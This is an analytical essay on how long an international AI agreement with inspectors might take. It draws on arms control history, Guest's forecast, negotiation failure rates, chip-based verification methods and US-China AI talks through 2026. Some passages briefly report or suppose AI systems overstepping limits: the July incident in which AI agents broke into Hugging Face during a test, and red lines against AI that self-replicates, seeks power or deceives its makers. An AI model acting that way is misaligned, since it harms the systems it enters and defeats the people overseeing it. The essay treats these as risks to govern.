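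The work required few new rules, because the convention already defined chemical weapons and the inspectors' rights, and it let the Executive Council set a special timetable for countries that joined after 2007. The OPCW also had trained staff and sixteen years' experience of watching countries destroy such weapons. Preparing for its first inspection had taken more than four years, so without the OPCW the work would have taken much longer or been much more improvised.

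The Joint Mission ended in September 2014, after Syria's declared chemicals had left the country. In April 2017 another sarin attack killed scores of people in Khan Shaykhun, and UN and OPCW investigators blamed the government. Syria had therefore either hidden some of its sarin or made more. The inspectors had arrived quickly and supervised the destruction of a large stockpile, but they could not establish that it was everything Syria had.

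### What made the quick cases quick

| | Chernobyl conventions | INF Treaty | Iraq | Syria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast stage | Accident to adoption, 5 months | Signature to first inspection, under 7 months | Resolution to first inspection, 41 days | Attack to inspectors' arrival, 41 days |
| Parties | 62 states drafted, 3 had to consent | 2 | 1 state inspected, under Security Council orders | 1 state inspected, after an American-Russian deal |
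| Existing organisation | IAEA | None, but both sides had large armed forces | IAEA for nuclear sites, none for the rest | OPCW |
| Existing text | Guidelines | None when talks began | An ordinary safeguards agreement, much too weak | A complete treaty |
| Coercion | None | New American missiles added some pressure | Military defeat and sanctions | Threat of air strikes |
| What inspectors could see | Nothing | Listed missile sites | Any site in Iraq | Declared sites, and others that OPCW members named |

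In these cases, no large group of states quickly agreed to let inspectors into their own sensitive sites. The agreement with many parties had no inspectors, and neither did the Partial Test Ban, which three governments negotiated in ten days in 1963. The inspections applied either to two governments that had each decided to accept them or to one government under threat.

Egel and Vaynman's advice fits this pattern. They recommend negotiating with many states when countries broadly agree on the problem and complying demands little of them, as with reporting accidents. When one or two rivals are the main concern, they think direct talks with those rivals work better. Two governments can also inspect each other without building an international organisation. In the treaties Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined, bilateral agreements relied on the parties' own inspectors 95 per cent of the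 time, compared with roughly half the time for agreements with more members.

Coercion can replace years of bargaining, but not with countries such as the United States, the Soviet Union or China, each of which could have vetoed any such resolution against itself. Iraq's behaviour suggests that a government forced to admit inspectors will try to mislead them, so the time saved at the start may be lost later.

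Governments can create some of the other conditions before any crisis. They can write guidelines, as the IAEA did before Chernobyl, or a full treaty with rules for countries that join late. They can keep trained inspectors in an existing organisation, and practise inspections before a treaty is in force, as the Americans did in 1988. They can also let a treaty take effect once a few countries have joined, at least when its duties are as modest as reporting accidents.

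The time this saves varies widely. In Iraq, the IAEA's experience seems to have saved a few weeks compared with UNSCOM's first chemical inspection. In Syria, having a finished treaty and a working OPCW may have saved years.

Preparation alone did not make governments want an agreement. The American proposal on nuclear accidents made no progress between 1981 and 1986. The Soviet Union accepted inspectors at its missile bases after its leaders changed their view of secrecy, a change that drafting in Geneva could not have brought about.

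A shock also tends to speed up agreement on the particular thing that has just gone wrong. Chernobyl did little to speed up work on protecting nuclear material from theft, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, even though the IAEA oversaw a convention on that subject too. The terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001 were much more relevant to theft, and that same month the IAEA asked a group of experts to draft a stronger version of the convention, covering nuclear plants and material stored within a country, as a working group had recommended in May. Yet governments did not adopt the amendment until July 2005, and it entered into force only in 2016, because two thirds of the convention's members had to ratify it. The amendment had an alarming event, an established organisation and an existing text behind it, but it also set rules for how governments guard their own nuclear plants, and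 several of them wanted to decide that themselves.

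## Estimating from this record how long an AI agreement would take

In 2023 Oliver Guest, a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, used the record of past agreements to forecast how long an AI agreement would take. His best guess was four years from a surge of concern about extreme AI risks to a signed agreement between the United States and China, with a 90 per cent range of two to eight years.

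Guest had a demanding agreement in mind. It would ban training runs, the long computations in which AI systems learn from data, if they seemed likely to produce a powerful system that did not do what people intended. Governments would identify risky runs by signs such as the amount of computing power they used. They would check compliance through on-site inspections, dedicated institutions and mechanisms built into chips. The United States and its allies would first agree informally on what they wanted, then negotiate with China.

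The four years start at what Guest calls a "risk awareness moment", when officials and the public are worried enough that drastic measures become possible, though not inevitable.

### How Guest reached four years

Guest started from five reference classes, sets of past cases whose averages serve as a starting estimate for a new one. He weighted each class by how informative he thought it was about AI.

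| Reference class | What the time covers | Average in years | Weight | Average × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American-Soviet and American-Russian treaties on strategic nuclear weapons | Start of formal talks to signature | 3.4 | 10% | 0.34 |
| First agreements on a major category of nuclear weapons (SALT I, the INF Treaty and the Non-Proliferation Treaty) | Start of formal talks to signature | 3.9 | 20% | 0.78 |
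| Comprehensive safeguards agreements of richer countries | Joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty to the agreement's entry into force | 9.4 | 20% | 1.88 |
| Multilateral agreements since 1945 | First written proposal to signature | 2.9 | 20% | 0.58 |
| Those multilateral agreements that concerned security and that a great power proposed | First written proposal to signature | 3.2 | 30% | 0.96 |
| Weighted average | | | | 4.54 |

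He then lowered the result to four years, mainly because he expected frightened leaders to negotiate faster than the leaders in his historical cases. He also thought that AI tools might help negotiators find compromises and that researchers could do some of the preparation in advance. He made small upward adjustments because AI is somewhat harder to verify than many of the weapons in his sample, and because international agreements seem to have become rarer since the Cold War.

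### What the average measures

Safeguards agreements have a fifth of the weight but account for about two fifths of the weighted average. They don't belong in an estimate of the time to signature, because the count starts only after a country has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Such countries have also had a model text to work from since 1971, so the long gaps probably reflect a lack of urgency more than hard bargaining. Without these agreements, the average falls to 3.3 years.

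These agreements would be more useful for estimating the next stage, when countries that have accepted a treaty arrange to be inspected. Guest expected that stage to be short.

The other classes overlap. SALT I is in both the first and second, and the fifth is a subset of the fourth. Guest points out that overlapping classes make the cases look less varied than they are, and says he tried to allow for this when he chose his range.

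The averages also leave out most of the pre-negotiation, a limitation Guest acknowledges. By this measure even the Comprehensive Test Ban would count as quick, because it took two years and eight months from formal talks to signature, less than the average for any of his five classes.

Changing the starting point of one treaty can shift the estimate. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took just under three years if counted from the first American draft in August 1965, and nearly ten if counted from Ireland's first resolution in 1958. If Guest started from the draft, switching to the resolution would raise his average for the second class from 3.9 to about 6.2 years and his overall average to about five.

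The choice matters less for the AI forecast if governments start talking soon after they become alarmed. Guest thought they would start within months. They did after Hiroshima and Chernobyl, but after the discoveries in Iraq in 1991, they took about five years to begin negotiating the Additional Protocol, even though they had the IAEA's staff to help draft it.

### Who proposes an agreement, and how long it will last

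Guest gives half the weight to data that the political scientist Nicole Simonelli helped to collect. *International Multilateral Agreement Negotiations* (Gilligan and Simonelli 2006) introduced a database of 170 agreements on many subjects. The database records how long the negotiations lasted, who made the first proposal and how many states took part. Earlier researchers mostly lacked such data.

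Simonelli (2011), in *Bargaining over International Multilateral Agreements*, used data on 168 agreements to test several possible influences on the length of talks, including the number of parties, how long the agreement would last, and the involvement of international and private organisations. She found that the effect of who made the first proposal depended on the subject. Talks took longer when an intergovernmental organisation such as the United Nations proposed a security agreement, but were shorter when it proposed an agreement on another subject.

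The conventions after Chernobyl fit the second pattern, since the IAEA's staff supplied the drafts and governments finished in months. It is less clear why security agreements differ. Perhaps governments let international organisations propose the security agreements that no powerful state wants to push, in which case the organisation does not cause the delay. Either way, the finding gives some support to Guest's choice to put the most weight on security agreements that a great power proposed, which took only slightly longer on average than multilateral agreements in general.

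Permanent agreements also seem to take longer to negotiate. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) examined a random sample of agreements on different subjects and found that those without an end date took twice as long to negotiate as those that had one or were expected to be short-lived. The political scientist James Fearon had suggested a reason in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*. In his model, states first bargain over a deal and then decide repeatedly whether to keep it. States that expect to deal with each other for a long time have more reason to keep the agreement, because cheating would lose them years of cooperation. But they also have more reason to hold out for better terms, because they may have to live with whatever they accept for years.

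This is a problem for Guest's assumption that fear will speed up the talks. Fear of a disaster would give leaders more reason to avoid delay, but they would also have more reason to hold out for better terms if the agreement might settle for decades who can build the most powerful AI systems. Guest accepts that even highly motivated governments might go slowly, but for a different reason. They may want to learn more about which safety measures work before they commit to any.

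A temporary AI agreement might therefore be quicker to reach, though it would not remove every objection, as President Carter found with his offers of a short-term test ban.

### Negotiations that produced nothing

An average of signed agreements leaves out every negotiation that failed. Trade talks show how much difference this can make. Moser and Rose, in *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?*, found an average of 28 months for 88 concluded regional trade agreements. Konken (2021), in *Choosing not to conclude*, traced every attempt by the United States and Canada to negotiate a preferential trade agreement between 1980 and 2020. About 46 per cent had failed, after at least 161 years of talks in total.

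Konken counted a negotiation as failed if the parties had not met for at least 18 months and had no recorded plan to meet in the following 12. Many attempts lapsed after a change of leader. Others ended because of events nobody had planned for, such as the military coup in Thailand that led to the end of its talks with Canada. Investment treaties did somewhat better. *Lessons from Failed BITs and PTAs* (Konken and Lee, 2020) found that about a third of American and Canadian attempts to negotiate them had failed.

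Suppose successful talks take a median of four years, but 46 per cent of all talks fail. A government that starts negotiating would then have a 27 per cent chance of an agreement within four years, not the 50 per cent that the successful cases alone would suggest.

The true failure rate for an AI agreement could be lower. Konken argues that trade talks fail more often now because tariffs are already low and leaders lose little when talks fail. After an AI disaster, they would presumably lose a great deal. But the UN Atomic Energy Commission began work within a year of Hiroshima and produced no agreement. The test-ban talks of 1977 to 1980 and the attempt to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention also failed. An average that includes only signed treaties leaves out all three failures.

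Guest's figure of four years applies only if governments negotiate seriously enough that they would eventually succeed, a condition that people who quote the figure may miss. He put the chance of such negotiations at about 40 per cent, assuming that the surge of concern had occurred and that at least ten people in his field were working mainly on getting an agreement. To get this number, he multiplied a 60 per cent chance that the United States and its allies would agree on what they wanted by a 70 per cent chance that serious talks with China would follow.

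His range of two to eight years fits a lognormal curve, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail of slow outcomes, whose midpoint is four years. Combining it with the 40 per cent gives these chances of a signed agreement:

| Years after the surge of concern | If governments negotiate seriously | Allowing for the chance that they don't |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5% | 2% |
| 3 | 25% | 10% |
| 4 | 50% | 20% |
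| 5 | 70% | 28% |
| 8 | 95% | 38% |

On Guest's numbers, there is only about a one-in-five chance of an agreement within four years of the surge, and even that assumes no catastrophe happens first.

The 40 per cent figure is the weakest part of the forecast, because Guest based it on his own judgement rather than past cases. He was more than 90 per cent confident that nobody had published good data on how many proposed agreements governments make. However, the political scientist Sarah Kreps has compiled something close to this for arms control. Her dataset, *The Institutional Design of Arms Control Agreements*, covers all arms control agreements proposed since 1945 and gives dates of signature and entry into force for those that got that far. Researchers could use it to test Guest's figure, though they would have to decide which proposals were serious.

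### Fewer agreements with inspectors

More recent history suggests caution about the chance of an agreement. The Alva Myrdal Centre, a nuclear disarmament research centre at Uppsala University in Sweden, keeps a database of 128 arms control agreements signed between 1817 and 2021. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026) used it to count agreements that let an independent body check what states say they are doing. They found 17 new ones in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. One of those two, the New START treaty on American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Nearly 40 per cent of the agreements in the database had no oversight of any kind.

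The analysis came out of a two-day research event, so the exact counts may change. The 1990s were also unusual, because the end of the Cold War let governments finish talks that had been stuck for years. Still, two new agreements in twenty years is a low rate.

This evidence bears more on whether governments will reach an agreement than on how quickly. Guest used the decline in agreements as a small reason to expect slower talks, but it is a better reason to lower his 40 per cent estimate, because his averages leave out negotiations that fail or never start.

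Wan and colleagues conclude that verified agreements need mutual trust at a moment when both sides feel highly vulnerable. An article in War on the Rocks argues, against the common view, that arms control is possible even when relations are poor. The history of nuclear testing partly supports this, since the superpowers trusted each other very little when they agreed on the Partial Test Ban. But that treaty had no inspectors. The INF Treaty, which did, became possible only after Soviet leaders changed their minds.

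### From signature to working inspectors

Guest expected little delay once governments had signed. He gave a 70 per cent chance that within six months the agreement would be fully in force or states would be mostly following it informally. He again reasoned that alarmed governments would want protection quickly. They might start applying the rules during the talks to show good faith.

None of the four main regimes entered into force within six months.

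| Regime | Signature to entry into force | Signature to first inspections |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA Statute | 9 months | Over 5 years |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 20 months | About 3½ years to the first safeguards agreements |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 4 years and 3 months | 4 years and 4 months |
| Comprehensive Test Ban | Not in force after 30 years | None |

These treaties had many parties, whereas Guest had in mind an agreement between China and a group of countries led by the United States. The INF Treaty may be a closer comparison. It entered into force just under six months after signature, and inspections began a month later. Guest also thought it at least 40 per cent likely that the AI agreement would start as something less formal than a treaty. An informal agreement could avoid a two-thirds vote in the US Senate, as the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran did. A later president could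 also abandon it more easily, as happened with the Iran deal.

Guest's alternative test, whether states mostly follow the agreement, is much easier to pass. The Comprehensive Test Ban might pass it, since its signatories appear to have stopped testing. But governments could rely less on a rival's promise in an agreement on AI training, because training would be harder to detect than a large underground explosion. Guest recognised this problem and said any long delay would probably happen because governments did not trust each other enough to proceed without rigorous verification, and because that verification was slow to build. He thought they could work out most of the details during the negotiations, but he had not looked at how long past inspectorates took.

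Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues (2026), in *Signed but Not Sealed*, used the Uppsala database to test a version of the idea that intrusive inspections slow ratification. They found no significant relationship between the number of verification mechanisms in an agreement and the share of signatories that had not ratified it. Whether an agreement had two parties or many did not matter either. They suspect that domestic politics explains the gap between signing and ratification, and point out that a change of government becomes more likely the longer a treaty waits.

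This is mildly encouraging for an AI agreement with strict inspections, but the study measured whether states ratified, not how long they took. It may also miss states that dislike inspections enough to refuse to sign.

The United States took an average of a year and a half to negotiate 20 bilateral trade agreements, and more than three and a half years to reach implementation, according to Peterson Institute for International Economics figures reported by the World Economic Forum (2016). If both figures start from the beginning of talks, more than half of the time came after the governments had agreed. Trade deals are less urgent than an AI agreement would be after a disaster, but they don't need a new inspectorate.

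A 2023 report produced under the Bristol AI Safety Centre estimated that full oversight would take 6 to 12 months to establish after an AI agreement took effect, with the first on-site inspection after about six months. Preparation and help from companies might shorten the time to full oversight to between one and three months. Chip makers, for example, could start monitoring how customers use their chips before any law required it.

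The author cited the OPCW's quick start in support of the Bristol estimate, but that start followed more than four years of preparation. The American agency that inspected Soviet missile bases is better evidence because it was ready in just over five months, though its task was simpler. The IAEA took about five years.

An estimate of 6 to 12 months is therefore plausible if the United States and China inspect each other, or if they have already tested the equipment and trained the inspectors. It looks too optimistic for a new international organisation starting from nothing. Nobody has yet inspected a country's AI training under a treaty, so even the easier case may involve problems that the missile inspectors did not have.

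### How the dates compare with AI forecasts

Suppose that the surge of concern came at the end of 2026 and that governments then negotiated seriously. Guest's midpoint would put a signed agreement at the end of 2030. Allowing six months for it to take effect and another 6 to 12 to set up oversight, inspectors would be fully at work between the end of 2031 and the end of the following June. His range for signature would move those dates forward or back:

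| Time from the surge to signature | Signature | Full oversight |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | End of 2028 | End of 2029 to mid-2030 |
| 4 years | End of 2030 | End of 2031 to mid-2032 |
| 8 years | End of 2034 | End of 2035 to mid-2036 |

Whether this is soon enough depends on which AI forecast is right, and the forecasts differ by decades. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, gave a roughly 60 per cent chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. If such a system existed by then and was the danger the agreement was meant to control, even at the fast end of Guest's range the agreement would only have been signed, with no inspectors in place.

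In July 2026, forecasters on Metaculus, a public prediction site, expected the first general AI system in October 2032. Oversight would start only a few months before that date on the four-year estimate, and about three years after it on the eight-year estimate.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with good forecasting records, reported much later dates in June 2026. Among those who expected artificial general intelligence this century, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for skilled forecasters. The institute used a demanding definition, and has said that its median expert seems to be substantially underestimating recent progress. If these dates are right, even a slow treaty could take effect in time. The Chemical Weapons Convention took just over thirteen years from the American draft of 1984 to its first inspection. An AI treaty that took as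 long, starting at the end of 2026, would have its first inspection in early 2040.

An agreement may also need to be in place well before the date in a forecast. The Bristol report suggested that, perhaps two years before AI transformed the economy, societies might already depend on it too heavily to restrain it. The report still estimated at least a 40 per cent chance that governments would have enough time for an agreement like Guest's.

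Slow AI progress would not necessarily give negotiators all the extra years. If governments become seriously worried only after they see what advanced systems can do, the surge of concern would come later too. A forecast of 2050 would leave more than twenty years for a treaty only if governments started work long before the danger was obvious.

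## 2023 to 2026: how far the steps towards an AI agreement have come

The United States and China have agreed to hold talks about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. As of early December 2026, they had not announced any negotiations on limiting AI development or inspecting it. In the terms used for the older treaties, they are in pre-negotiation. But private researchers have drafted a full treaty, and engineers have tested some of the tools that inspectors would need.

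### Scientists' meetings

The closest counterpart to Pugwash is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, where senior scientists from China and the West meet as individuals and sign joint statements. Participants have included Yoshua Bengio from Canada and Andrew Yao from China, both winners of the Turing Award, computer science's best-known prize. The group's first four meetings took place in under two years.

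| Place | Date | Main requests |
|---|---|---|
| Near Oxford | October 2023 | Registration of the most capable models, and a third of AI research budgets for safety |
| Beijing | March 2024 | "Red lines" against AI that copies or improves itself without human approval, seeks power, deceives its makers, or helps with weapons of mass destruction or serious cyberattacks |
| Venice | September 2024 | Agreements on preparing for AI emergencies, and research on verification |
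| Shanghai | July 2025 | Proof of safety from developers, and red lines that governments can verify |

These statements leave the hardest definitions open. A ban on AI that improves itself without human approval, for example, needs a rule on how closely people must check its work. Another unofficial series has covered such questions. At its thirteenth round, in Dubai in November 2025, more than 30 Chinese and American participants discussed how to sort AI risks into tiers and what each side means by "loss of control", according to *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025), a notice from CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University. A third series, which includes both officials and private experts, had AI on its agenda in Beijing in August 2026, according to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation*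 (2026).

Some of the experts' ideas resemble later government policy. The newsletter AI Safety China reported that in May 2026 Cai Cuihong, of Fudan University in Shanghai, suggested that the two countries exchange information on safety incidents and methods for testing models. By November the American treasury secretary was promising much the same. Officials could easily have thought of these ideas themselves, so the resemblance doesn't show that he got them from her or from any meeting.

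### Talks between governments

The United States and China first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, says they made little progress because the United States sent technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy experts who wanted US export controls on advanced chips lifted. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China saw the talks largely as a way to steady the whole relationship. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping did agree that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

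Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new dialogue on AI. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) reports that the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said one aim was to keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors". Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, held the first round in New York four months later, during trade talks that Caixin, a Chinese news outlet, dates to 20 September. China's commerce ministry described the round as part of the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

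Attaching AI to the trade talks gives the United States and China a regular occasion to meet. But a quarrel over tariffs could then interrupt the AI talks, and safety would be discussed alongside the dispute over chips. The Carnegie Endowment opposes any deal in which the United States eases its chip controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. The American government seems to agree, since it tightened the controls again in November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

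At their summit in Washington in late September, the presidents agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold another round of talks by November. The channel might cover incidents like the one in July, when nearly 700 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during an OpenAI test. That attack may have made a warning channel seem more urgent, but it did not start the dialogue, because the presidents had agreed to hold talks two months before it.

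Like the convention on reporting nuclear accidents that governments adopted after Chernobyl, the channel raises the question of which accidents a country must report. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then need to agree on a threshold for warning each other and assign technical staff. In mid-November they had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

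In a speech reported in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), Bessent also said he expected the two sides to share "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". Sharing these would teach technical staff in each country how the other measures danger. Seismologists had to learn this in 1958 while diplomats waited for their answer.

After the Shenzhen meeting of 19 November, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This would go well beyond the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. However, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included it. In the Chinese version, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always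 Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi spoke more generally of keeping AI "under human control". Neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance.

The two governments had set the second round of the AI dialogue for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News, but it is unclear whether it took place then. *China pushes back after US warns of growing risks for American firms*, a 1 December Associated Press article carried by WPXI, covered the state of relations without mentioning the meeting, though it was mainly about business. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

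The two governments also differ on where wider rules should come from. China's foreign ministry said in September that it wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI (Xinhua). Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation". Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the current relationship allows.

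### A treaty with one ratification

An international AI treaty already exists, but it deals with different risks. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, adopted its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence in May 2024, after an intergovernmental committee had worked on the text for two years. The committee included the member states, the European Union and eleven other states, among them the United States, according to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*.

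The convention requires governments to make sure the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It does not cover national defence, lets governments exempt activities that protect national security, and has no inspectors. China is not a party. A government could comply fully while a company on its territory built a dangerous system, as long as the company did not violate the rights the convention protects.

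The convention opened for signature in September 2024, and the European Union, the United States and Britain signed straight away. It needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three from Council of Europe members. Two years later only the European Union had deposited one, according to *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio. The European Parliament had backed the convention by 455 votes to 101, the Greek site Newsbeast reported. The convention also has a waiting period of at least three months, so even if four more governments had ratified in early December 2026, it could not have taken effect before April 2027.

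By then more than two and a half years would have passed since signature. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took twenty months to enter into force, even though it needed 43 ratifications. Portfolio's article describes the lawyer Mujib Jimoh's explanation for the slow ratification, which he calls "expressive hard law". The document is legally a binding treaty, but governments can show that they support human rights in AI just by signing it. They gain little more by ratifying, and may have to change their laws and answer to a conference of the parties that interprets the text. This fits the earlier findings on why leaders sign treaties and then leave them unratified. It applies less to a treaty against an imminent danger, because governments would want the protection as well as the credit.

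### A draft treaty to stop superintelligence

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a much more demanding text, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. MIRI, an American organisation, expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction unless governments stop its development. The draft would create a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and monitor runs down to a hundredth of that size. Outside researchers estimate that OpenAI used about twenty times the limit to train GPT-4 in 2022.

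The draft's verification plan would work roughly like this:

- Governments would find and count the advanced chips in their countries, and inspectors would monitor the factories that make new ones.
- Anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a leading AI chip of 2023, would have to move it to a monitored site.
- Inspectors at those sites would check what the chips were doing.
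- Governments would pool intelligence and reports from whistleblowers, and could demand challenge inspections of suspected secret sites.

The figure of 16 is reasonable because that many H100s would need about five years to reach the limit. A secret cluster of 10,000 would need about three days. These estimates assume that each chip achieves perhaps 40 per cent of its theoretical maximum of about 10¹⁵ operations a second.

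The limit would weaken as researchers found more efficient ways to train AI. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, it would halve six times during four years of negotiation. A training run of 10²⁴ operations could then match the performance of one that takes 64 times as many today, or about three times the estimated number used to train GPT-4.

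MIRI's draft therefore also bans research into better training methods. This is probably its hardest rule to verify, since such research may involve only a few people and modest computers. MIRI acknowledges that governments do not yet have the political will for an agreement like this. The draft can still save negotiators time by showing them which definitions they need, as the American draft did for chemical weapons in 1984, although the American draft came from a government that was taking part in the negotiations.

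### Which monitoring methods work

Mauricio Baker had earlier proposed starting AI verification with a limited system. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which he wrote with colleagues, describes six largely independent ways to check compliance, using security features inside chips, devices attached to chips, and people such as whistleblowers. If one method failed, others could make up for it, but many of the technologies have yet to be built or properly tested.

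| Method | What it could show | State of testing |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and records of power supply | Where large data centres are and roughly how big | Researchers use it on known sites |
| Signed reports from a chip ("attestation") | Whether the chip is running approved software | On sale, but breakable by someone with physical access |
| Location software | Which country a chip is in | Nvidia had built an optional version by late 2025 |
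| Repeating parts of a training run | Whether the developer described it truthfully | Tried on small models |
| Monitoring devices on network cables | How chips are working together | Mostly proposals |

Companies developed attestation so that customers could trust a cloud provider's computers with private data. In October 2025, academic researchers showed that someone with physical access to a machine could extract the secret keys behind attestation reports using equipment costing less than $1,000. Under a treaty, the government being inspected would have that access and could spend far more.

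In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed checking a developer's account of a training run by repeating parts of it. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model it was training. Inspectors would later collect snapshots from a random sample of chips, and the developer would have to provide records of the training that produced each one. The inspectors would then repeat short stretches of the training to see whether they got the same result.

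If a country declared a million chips and secretly used 10,000 of them for a forbidden run, inspectors who checked 300 of the declared chips at random would have a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one of the 10,000. They would therefore not need to check every chip. But this sampling would not find chips that the country never declared, and safeguards in Iraq had the same weakness.

An AI inspectorate would also have to detect violations faster than the IAEA, whose shortest timeliness goal is one month. Those 10,000 chips could pass MIRI's limit in about three days, so inspectors who came once a month would usually find out after the run had finished. The inspectorate would need equipment that reports continuously, and therefore a great deal of trust in that equipment.

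### Staffing an AI inspectorate

No international AI inspectorate exists. Andersson Sundén and colleagues at Uppsala propose a new organisation modelled on the OPCW, which has experience with private industry, but it would rely first on continuous monitoring like the test ban's. The monitoring network would collect data on electricity, chip exports and cloud computing use. Inspectors would visit when something looked odd or a member asked, and would routinely visit the largest facilities.

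The team's figures on older treaties support the emphasis on remote monitoring. International inspectorates have used it eight or nine times as often as governments that inspect each other. But all ten clauses that forbid interference with national satellites and sensors are in bilateral treaties. An AI treaty with many members would probably need such a clause too, because governments are likely to do some of the monitoring themselves.

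Recruiting inspectors for an AI agreement may be harder than it was for the OPCW. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of IAEA and OPCW inspectors at 80,000 to 130,000 dollars a year. Senior engineers working on the most advanced AI may earn between 500,000 and 3 million dollars. Two hundred inspectors at even 500,000 dollars each would cost 100 million dollars a year, more than half of what the IAEA spends on all its safeguards.

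The organisation would not need people like that for every job, since technicians could count chips and check seals. It could also borrow specialists from governments, as the IAEA did for Iraq. If it borrowed them from companies, they might have to inspect their employers' rivals.

AI inspectors' procedures would also go out of date faster. Chemical inspectors still largely use rules from 1997, whereas the Uppsala team expects AI capabilities to change substantially every six to 24 months. An inspectorate that took four years to prepare could train its first staff for systems that nobody was building any more.

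### How useful the nuclear comparison is

In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda and McKeon (2026) warn that people who borrow from nuclear history often mix up two kinds of verification. The IAEA checks whether a country's civil nuclear programme is civil. Arms control treaties let rival governments check each other's compliance with agreed limits. A plan for AI could combine the two, monitoring companies' data centres as the IAEA monitors civil nuclear programmes, and a rival's military as an arms control treaty does. It would then need the cooperation of both industry and the military.

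Panda, a nuclear weapons specialist, has also criticised the broader comparison between nuclear weapons and AI in a Foreign Affairs article with Chris LaRoche. But he and McKeon think nuclear experience offers useful guidance on verification. They urge experts to prepare the technical work now, even if a political opening seems unlikely. They also say that the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political and that AI verification will probably face the same problem. Both points fit the history of the test ban, because the seismologists' network was ready for negotiators when governments finally wanted a ban but did not create that political will.

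Wan, Miars and colleagues, another team from the Uppsala event, tried to measure how far danger explains the strength of verification. *Trust but Quantify* scores 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on features such as inspectors' access and whether inspections were automatic. Treaties on high-risk weapons scored only about 14 points higher on average than those on low-risk ones. START I, an American-Soviet treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, scored 59, while the Biological Weapons Convention scored 19. The team chose the weights, so the exact scores matter little, but a gap that large between two treaties on very dangerous weapons suggests that politics mattered more than danger. The team expects governments to accept reporting duties for AI more readily than deep access to their systems.

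Mark Daley argues in War on the Rocks that better verification can make an agreement harder to reach. He imagines a treaty under which the United States and China declare every large training run. Inspectors checking those declarations would want data on chips, network traffic and power use, but that data might also reveal how a company organises its research or how quickly a country could mobilise its computers for war. AI can also find patterns in old records, so governments would have to consider what a rival might learn from today's data in ten years.

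Daley proposes monitoring that can prove compliance without exposing anything else, and that lets the inspected country see what inspectors collected and kept. He calls this "filterability". The OPCW faced a simpler version of the problem with its "blinded" instrument. No one has yet shown that such monitoring can work for advanced computing against a determined government.

An AI treaty may take longer than the older ones did. Chemical companies supported a weapons ban partly because they earned little from chemical weapons, whereas AI companies would be giving up their main business. Verification would also be harder, because a country can destroy a chemical shell in front of inspectors but can't prove that it has deleted every copy of a model. This matters most if dangerous models already exist when the treaty takes effect. If the treaty comes earlier, inspectors can concentrate on training.

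Other differences could make an AI agreement faster. Most of the world's advanced computing power is in the United States and China, so those two governments could settle much of an agreement between them, without needing 44 named states to ratify it, as the nuclear test ban treaty requires. A few companies make the most advanced chips, so inspectors could start by counting the chips those companies produce. Governments that shared a strong fear of losing control of AI might also accept terms they would otherwise fight over for years, but it was not clear in 2026 that they shared that fear. Trump told the Shenzhen summit that the technology was "almost completely good", though he added that it needed watching.

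Daley's treaty is most plausible when neither country expects a short lead to become permanent. A country that expects to win has little reason to give its rival early warning, and similar thinking helped defeat the atomic plans of 1946. McGuire thinks the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.
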